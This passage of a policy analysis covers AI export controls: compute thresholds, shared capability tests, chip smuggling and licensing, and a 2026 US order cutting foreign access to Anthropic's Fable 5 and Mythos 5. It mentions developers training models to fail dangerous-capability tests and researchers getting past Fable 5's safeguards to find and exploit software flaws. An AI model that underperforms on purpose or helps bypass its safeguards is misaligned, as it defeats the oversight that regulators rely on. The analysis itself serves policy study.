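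The leadership test is the vaguest part. According to ChinaTalk, it covers models in the global top 10 in public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms. The rankings can measure overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, among other things. A fairly weak model could therefore qualify because many people use it, and a developer could bring its model under control by making it one of the ten safest. The draft does not name a ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree.

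A model's rank also depends on its competitors. If ten better models come out, a model that can help write malicious code drops off the list but remains just as useful to a criminal.

### A worked example

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule:

compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

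Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and trains it on 40 trillion tokens. Training compute is about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If every parameter were active, training on the same tokens would take about 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 56 times as much.

Suppose the developer then distils this model into a small one with 30 billion parameters, all active, and trains it on 10 trillion tokens. That takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how each rule, if in force, would treat the two models.

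| Rule | Large model (1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Distilled model (1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Rescinded US control on weights (10²⁶ FLOP) | Not covered: 12% of the line | Not covered: under 2% of the line |
| China's draft (10²⁶ FLOP, two trillion parameters or global top 10) | Covered because of its size | Not covered unless it ranks in a top 10 or used sensitive data |
| EU AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP) | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not covered unless the Commission designates it |
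| Proposal by Scher and colleagues (ban above 10²⁴ FLOP) | Banned | Banned |

The large model is only 20% above the EU line. If the developer had used 33 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, the total would have been 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the line. The model would probably be slightly worse but hardly less dangerous. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP with the same design, the developer would need about 333 trillion tokens.

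The distilled model is the bigger problem for nonproliferation. It may have kept some of the large model's dangerous abilities, it runs on far cheaper equipment, and three of the four rules might not cover it. One remedy would be to cover any model, whatever its size, that a developer trains mainly on a covered model's answers. This would be hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot easily tell where training data came from.

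### How a fixed line goes stale

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes a ninth of that two years later, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Even if a country enforced the 10²⁶ threshold perfectly, its developers could by then lawfully export a model as capable as the ones officials had wanted to stop.

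Estimates of the rate vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a 1.8- to 5.3-fold improvement a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year in January 2025. In a rough analysis that December, Aaron Scher, one of the researchers behind the 10²⁴ proposal, suggested that the rate for catching up with existing capabilities might be as high as 60-fold a year.

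| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years for what took 10²⁶ FLOP | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 17 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text after their initial training. Scher estimated how cheaply someone can match an existing model, which is closer to the question nonproliferation officials face, but his figure is much less certain.

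The parties would have to revise the line regularly, and they might disagree about whether to raise or lower it. A government that wants to protect its lead over a rival will raise the line as the best models improve, since it has little reason to guard old ones. A government worried about terrorists should lower it, because the fixed level of capability that Toner describes takes less compute to reach each year. If that compute falls threefold annually, a line of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ within two years. Each cut would bring more small companies and universities under the rules.

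China's commerce ministry, by contrast, plans to take technologies off its export control list once they are no longer advanced, according to its answers to journalists in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (reprinted by ITHome, 2026). This makes sense if the goal is to protect Chinese industry, and ChinaTalk sees the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. But it is a poor way to keep a dangerous ability from criminals. The ministry would also exclude technology that is already public. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to rush to release large models before the rules become final.

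Scher and colleagues accept that their threshold would weaken as methods improved, so they would also restrict some research into better algorithms. This would slow the weakening, but the agreement would then cover know-how as well as large computing clusters.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Other entries in China's draft depend more on what the technology does. The draft would ban exports of AI-driven tools for generating and mutating malicious code. The ministry explained this entry by citing the danger of non-state actors obtaining such technology. The draft would also restrict some tools for finding software flaws. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, the criteria include accuracy, success rate and the depth of the tasks they can complete. These entries are a better starting point for a joint agreement than the ones based on size.

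A shared capability test would work in a similar way. For cyber misuse, testers could put a model in a simulated company network and record how much of an attack it completes without help. For biological misuse, they could ask it to solve practical laboratory problems and compare its answers with those of specialists. The parties would agree on a threshold score, and the rules would cover any model that reached it, however little compute the developer had used.

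Tests of dangerous capabilities already exist. Götting and colleagues (2025) built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus labs. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. If the rules had covered every model that scored at least as well as the average expert, they would have covered o3 in 2025. A model that passes could give expert advice, but the test doesn't measure how far a novice would get with that advice, because growing a virus is harder than answering questions.

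A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The testers may not have found the best way to question the model, or the developer may have trained it to do badly. A model that refuses dangerous requests also looks safe until someone removes its safeguards. Testers should therefore work with a version that has no safeguards, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. They would also need to repeat the tests after the model received further training or new tools.

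Tests cannot easily replace compute thresholds entirely, because a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, and a thief could steal the weights in the meantime. There are also too many small models to test them all. A better rule would use a fairly low compute threshold to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide which ones face restrictions. With a testing threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, both models in the worked example would be tested. If the distilled model proved harmless, the developer could export it freely after a delay. The threshold could also be wrong by a factor of two without doing much damage, because crossing it would lead only to a test.

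### Why rivals may refuse to share the questions

Bessent hopes to exchange testing standards with China, which is much easier than exchanging the tests themselves. A good biological test shows which steps in making a pathogen are difficult, and its answer key explains how to get past them. A realistic cyber test may contain unfixed software flaws, including some that an intelligence agency would like to keep for its own use.

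Sharing the questions can also ruin the test, because a developer that has seen them can train its model to fail and so escape the rule. A government might suspect its rival of arranging this. To test the rival's model, the tester also needs access to it without its safeguards, which the owner may see as an opportunity for spying.

The two countries could check that their tests give consistent results while keeping their questions secret. They could first agree on the subjects, the scoring method and the level of human expert performance that counts as a pass. Each would then write its own questions and run them on the same ten open-weight models, which both can download. If four models passed the American test, and the same four plus a fifth passed the Chinese test, negotiators could discuss the fifth model and adjust a pass mark if necessary, without either side revealing a question.

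This comparison would work only up to the level of the best open-weight models. If the most dangerous models are all closed, neither country can include the other's without permission. The tests might give the same results for the ten public models but different results for a stronger one.

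## Coordinating export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands and buys other equipment from Japanese and American firms such as Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in this chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A supplier group for chips can therefore be small, but any one member can undo much of the others' work.

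Members of a joint export control regime would have to agree on a list of controlled goods, align their licensing, track the goods after the first sale, check buyers, share intelligence and prosecute smugglers.

### Agreeing on a list

Control lists describe goods by measurable properties because customs officers cannot judge whether a chip is dangerous. For AI chips, the main American measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

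The United States wrote the present list largely by itself. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American toolmakers stood to lose business to foreign competitors unless allies followed. Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding with the United States in January 2023, which South Korea and Taiwan did not join. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and in September the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's better immersion lithography machines. The Dutch had kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019. In October 2023, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the American equipment controls.

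Japan and the Netherlands started restricting exports of chipmaking equipment nine to eleven months after the United States, and Chinese factories bought machines in the meantime. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to the company's accounts. ASML said that most of these machines were for older orders and less advanced chips, so the rise was not all stockpiling. But lithography machines work for many years, and late controls don't affect machines that have already arrived.

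A shared list has two precedents. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which had 17 members by the end. They agreed on its lists unanimously. CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia but not China or Taiwan. Its members also agree on the list by consensus, which makes it hard to extend or correct.

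Correcting a multilateral control can take years, as it did for intrusion software. In December 2013, Wassenaar's members added tools for creating, delivering or directing code that gets past a computer's defences to their control list, to stop companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The wording also covered technology for developing such code, which could include a researcher's explanation of a newly found flaw. When BIS proposed rules in 2015 to apply the control, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to warn a foreign colleague about an attack. BIS shelved the proposal, and the United States asked the other members for changes. In December 2017, the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The American rules took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the members first agreed the control, while EU countries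 had been applying it since the end of 2014.

A control list for AI would need review by working engineers before the vote and a quick way to amend it afterwards. Wassenaar normally changes its list once a year. SEMI (2026), the chip equipment industry's association, treats Wassenaar as the baseline before 2022 and lists six rounds of American rules between October 2022 and January 2025. In the September 2024 round, BIS waived its licence requirement for some new items exported to countries with equivalent national controls. Like-minded countries can align their controls this way without Russia's consent, which changes to the Wassenaar list require.

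### Aligning licensing policy

Countries with the same control list can still make different licensing decisions about the same buyer. Under CoCom, any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar leaves the decision to each government. A member that approves a sale another member has refused in the last three years should report it, but has up to 60 days to do so, and by then the goods may have shipped. What a buyer can get therefore depends on the most lenient member.

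The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was an attempt to set one policy for the whole world. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any destination, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains, and sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely.
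- Most other countries had a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s each for 2025 to 2027, although data centres that met security conditions could get more.
- China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained almost entirely barred.

The middle tier included friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland, which resented it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In between, exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS had to issue guidance in May 2026 to confirm that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence. It is hard for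 allies to align their controls with US policy when American exporters are unsure what that policy requires.

The United States has also relaxed its own controls. In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to China. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such licences with case-by-case review. The government collects a 25% tariff on the chips, which are assembled in Taiwan, by requiring them to pass through the United States on their way to China.

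By the end of May 2026, BIS had approved the export of nearly 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which the Pentagon lists as allegedly military-backed. These figures come from licensing records released by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and don't show how many chips were delivered. Beijing was slow to let its companies buy the chips. The first H200s took more than eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

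The H200 policy puts the Netherlands and Japan in an awkward position. Washington wants them to give up equipment sales so that China cannot make advanced chips, but it approves the sale of advanced American chips to China. One argument for doing both is that China stays dependent on foreign suppliers if it buys finished chips instead of the machines to make them. But Dutch officials can see that this is also the policy an American chip company would choose.

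### Following chips after the first sale

A buyer can import chips legally and then resell them abroad, so controls have to cover re-export. American law does this partly by claiming authority over goods made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rules, a factory in Taiwan or South Korea may need an American licence to sell a chip if it used American technology to make it. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security extended this authority to more foreign-made items in December 2024 and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. The new rule for foreign-made equipment exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. This authority lets Washington restrict sales from supplier countries whose own controls lag, but it relies on pressure rather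 than the consent that a club of supplier countries would rely on.

Until recently, US export licensing had a large geographical gap. American exporters needed licences to ship to about 40 countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Malaysia and Singapore were not among the 40. Federal prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, used this gap to send more than $300 million worth of servers through both countries to China in 2023 and 2024, with false papers about their destination. The Business Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reported his arrest in October 2026.

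On 19 November 2026, BIS closed part of the gap by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Smugglers can move to a sixth country and BIS can then add it to the list, but BIS will always be reacting to smugglers' moves unless that country's own customs service helps.

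The same rule covers renting chips remotely, since a Chinese company does not need to import a chip if it can use one in Malaysia over the internet. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work count as one. Those that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

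The rule soon had some effect. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia's B300 chips, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers because the rule also limits the foundries' freedom to decide whether a Chinese design needs a licence.

The rule's legal basis is less secure. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over rented computing. The House passed the bill in January (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. A company challenging the rule in court could argue that BIS would not have supported the bill if it already had this power.

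### Checking the buyer

How well a licence works depends on how well the company receiving it is vetted. New York Times reporters visited the Beijing address of New Matrix, a company approved to build servers with H200s, and found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The investigation, carried by The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), reported that the property managers had no record of the company and that its owners had ties to a private equity fund on an American trade blacklist. Three people told The Information that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

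In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted firms to businesses in which they owned at least half, to stop them from using affiliates to avoid the restrictions. BIS then suspended the rule for a year during a trade truce with China, until 9 November 2026 unless the suspension is renewed, according to its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

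When one member vets a buyer poorly, the others are unlikely to catch the mistake. A front company with a valid licence looks like any other customer to a customs officer in Taiwan. The remedy is to let any member raise questions about a buyer before the goods ship, as CoCom did with exceptional sales. But members would have to share their companies' customer lists, and neither Nvidia nor AMD would want the other's government contacts abroad to see its customers.

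Inspections after delivery can also fail. American prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers through a Southeast Asian company and diverted more than $510 million worth to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that the men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers in Supermicro boxes while the real ones were already on their way. One of the accused is a fugitive, and a Supermicro co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Inspectors who only count boxes will miss this kind of substitution, so they have to match serial numbers or run the machines.

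The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported chips to include a mechanism for verifying their location. The chip industry opposes it. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible and warned that they could damage trust in American products. Location verification would make it harder to fool an inspector with an empty box, but it could worry foreign buyers who suspect it does more than report a location.

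### Sharing intelligence and prosecuting

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, shows the value and limits of cooperation. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after noticing possible diversion. In June 2025 its agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department has since taken over a criminal investigation, but the joint statement quoted in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* announced no charges. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, four American agencies favoured blacklisting the company, but Commerce had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

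The two departments say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Nearly all of this enforcement is American, which is a weakness because the chips often pass through other countries. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers that may have held Nvidia chips. Singapore had no duty to enforce American export law. Extradition treaties usually require that an act be a crime in both countries, so a smuggler can be fairly safe in a country that has not adopted the same controls.

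CoCom's best-known failure shows why each member needs its own investigators. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, with computer controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. The companies described the equipment as simpler than it was, and their governments licensed it. The sale became public only in 1987. Every member had agreed to the list and had a veto, but this didn't prevent the sale because the licensing officers believed the false description.

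### How many chips matter

The number of chips that justifies enforcement depends on what someone could train with them. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and the developer achieves 40% of that in practice, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 29,000 chips to finish in that time.

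In the Lui case, 27 servers sold for about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 per chip at the usual eight chips per server. The costs in the table use that per-chip price.

| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Chips needed for a year | Cost of the 100-day set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 7,900 | $1 billion |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 790 | $100 million |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 79 | $10 million |

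At the same price, the servers in the Lui case would hold about 8,500 chips and those allegedly diverted in the Supermicro case about 14,500. In December 2025, prosecutors announced a smaller case, in which a network had put the labels of a fictional brand, "Sandkyan", on $160 million worth of chips, or about 4,500 chips at that price. Savov reported in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* that the announcement came on the same day Trump said he would allow H200 sales. Any one of these diversions would supply enough chips for a 10²⁵ run in 100 days, but not for a 10²⁶ run, which the Lui or Supermicro chips could complete within a year.

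Smuggling on this scale matters less than licensing if the aim is to hold back China. The 879,000 approved chips, if all were delivered and as fast as an H200, could carry out about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. But even small leaks matter a great deal if the aim is to keep third parties from training a dangerous model, because one in 300 of those chips would be enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today will take about 3,200 in two years.

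The American limit on renting chips looks strict by this measure, but a Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s and complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about 13 months without anyone needing a licence.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most powerful generation. The government has not said how many chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. In November, Bloomberg found Chinese regulatory filings that described a contract for Moonshot to rent 32 B300 servers in China. Moonshot disputed the filings, and after Bloomberg asked about them, the filings no longer named the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's China Spy Fallout Deepens*.

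If each of the 32 servers held eight chips, they held 256 in total. Even at more than twice the speed of an H100, those chips could complete only about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Moonshot also has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, which at H100 speed could complete nearly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. The servers may be evidence of a crime, but they could not have provided most of the computing power used to train a leading model.

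### Do the controls slow China?

The evidence on the effect of export controls is indirect, because nobody can observe China without them. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, less than a quarter of the number his office later approved for sale to China. Buyers in China also pay smugglers for Nvidia chips, which they would not do if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful as American ones.

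These facts suggest that the controls limit China's computing power, but the controls have not kept Chinese developers from making strong models. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models closely enough to shake investors' confidence in the American lead.

The opposing argument is that the controls push China to replace foreign suppliers sooner. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that was a runner-up for the Jimmy Carter Prize, argues that the controls strengthened Beijing's belief that it must not rely on any other power for critical technology. The essay also dates China's goal of self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing to 2020, so the October 2022 controls cannot have created that goal. They may still have given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Beijing's slowness in approving H200 purchases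 also supports the opposing argument, since a government desperate for chips would have approved them at once.

Banning chip sales to China probably leaves the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, unless equipment controls also make it harder for them to supply it. If this is right, the Dutch and Japanese equipment controls do more to delay China's switch to domestic chips than any US policy on finished chips, and the worst combination for the United States would be to keep the chip ban while the equipment controls weakened.

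### Controls that China could join

China cannot be a partner in controls aimed at it. The November rule applies to companies from 22 countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China among them, along with Iran and North Korea. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China has leverage because the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported.

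A list of forbidden buyers shared by the United States and China would have to leave out both countries and their close partners, so it would be much shorter than the American list. North Korea would be the easiest country to include. In 2017 China voted for Security Council Resolution 2397, which bans supplying North Korea with machinery and electrical equipment in customs categories that include chips and computers, so a joint measure would only have to enforce an existing ban. But the UN panel that investigated violations closed in 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal and China abstained, so the two governments would need another way to exchange evidence. Iran would be harder to include because China disputes the validity of the UN sanctions restored in 2025. Russia would have to be left out because it is a close partner of China.

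UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to maintain export controls that keep materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The United States and China could each apply a similar rule to AI chips under their own law. They would block sales to groups on the UN's terrorism lists, require sellers to identify the real owner of any large order, and tell each other about suspicious buyers in third countries. China would have to apply the rule to Huawei's AI chips as well, or a buyer refused American chips could go to Huawei.

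Intelligence sharing would be the weak point. Many of the front companies that American investigators look for are buying for China, and Beijing will not report those. It might report one that is buying for a criminal group, provided Washington does not use the information to find Chinese smuggling routes. Officials could reduce this risk by exchanging only the names of refused buyers, without revealing how they found them.

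A broader joint control would depend on a buyer's conduct instead of its nationality. Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining export controls with production limits so that governments everywhere could stop very large training runs. In principle, China could join either scheme on equal terms, but the United States would have to accept the same conditions, and neither government has offered to do so.

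Even well-run joint export controls would do little against a small terrorist group. Such a group is unlikely to spend $100 million on 2,900 chips to train its own model. But if it can get the weights of a model someone else has trained, a single server with eight chips may be enough to run it, and no licensing office can track every server of that size.

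## Controlling exports of models and foreign access to them

A finished model can leave a country without passing through customs. Its developer can send the weights to a foreign customer or load them onto its own servers abroad. It can also keep the weights at home and let foreigners use the model through an API. A foreign engineer may work with the weights in the developer's office, and a foreign company may buy the developer.

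A foreign customer who has a model's weights can run it indefinitely and remove its safeguards, while one with API access gets only the model's outputs, and the developer can filter those or close the account.

### What American law counts as an export

Under American law, sending controlled technology abroad electronically is an export, just like shipping it. If model weights are controlled, a developer exports them by copying them to its own servers in another country, even if no foreigner ever sees the file. Files that stay encrypted throughout are exempt, but this helps little with a working model, because a server has to decrypt the weights to run them.

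BIS, which licenses exports, has usually not treated API access as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that a foreigner who uses software on a remote server does not receive an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies still rely on those opinions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

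If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents are exempt, but a company with a Canadian and an Iranian engineer on temporary visas might need a licence to share the technology with the Iranian engineer and not with the Canadian.

The sale of a company falls mostly under investment law. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review a foreign purchase of an American developer, and the president can block it.

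### The control on weights that never took effect

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first American control on model weights, which it added to the US control list under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model above the compute threshold almost anywhere in the world. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries could have received them without a licence under certain conditions. The control also covered weights that a developer had trained abroad on advanced American chips, but it exempted open-weight models.

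Mayer Brown notes that the rule controlled weights and did not specify whether a model itself counts as technology, so a foreign customer could have kept using a covered model through an API. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. When officials became worried about a particular model in June 2026, they had no working control on weights and used other powers.

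### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and far fewer customers had access to it (National Law Review, 2026).

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

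If a company checked the nationality of 100 million users and got 1% of them wrong, it would misclassify a million people. Many users also never log in to Anthropic's own service. The National Law Review pointed out that companies build models into sales platforms and coding tools, which send requests to the API automatically. Anthropic may know which company is paying but not which employee typed the question.

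The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Later reports said an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) traced the concerns to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency. Officials also suspected that Chinese users could use American models to attack critical US infrastructure, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026).

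Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also do. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic conceded that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, but argued that if one narrow bypass were grounds for a recall, companies could hardly release new models at all.

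Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published the evidence outsiders would need to check its account. The two sides agreed on more than the dispute suggests, since Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The existing process, under an executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier, was voluntary. It let the government examine models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

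On 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of government-approved organisations. The exemption also covered "their foreign national employees", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 thus came back before Fable 5, which had more safeguards but stayed offline. The same day, another American developer released new models to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It did so at the government's request, without an export order.

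Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls. DW reported similar terms, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Any limits on Mythos 5 since then have had a different basis.

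### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this application of export control law unprecedented because it targeted the mere use of a model.

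The letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation, section 744.22(b), lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown sees several problems with this. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter did not identify that item. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including, for example, a Canadian accountant using Fable 5 for spreadsheets. The pending Remote Access Security Act also raises the same doubt about this order as about the limit on renting chips.

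Commerce could have argued that some of the model's answers contain controlled technology, since users receive those answers. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter named the two models and did not identify any controlled answers. BIS has also said that the mere possibility of access is not a release of technology.

Other lawyers were less dismissive. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew the order within weeks, so a court may never settle the matter. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

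The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That argument holds for published weights, which have no such chokepoint, but a closed model has one in the developer's servers, and the order took effect within hours. Anthropic could easily shut out everyone but had much more trouble shutting out only the people the government was worried about.

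A public entry on the control list would have had a firmer basis. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary category for items that the list does not yet cover. A published entry would also be far more useful in a joint agreement, because other governments could read and copy it, unlike a private letter.

### China's Announcement 48

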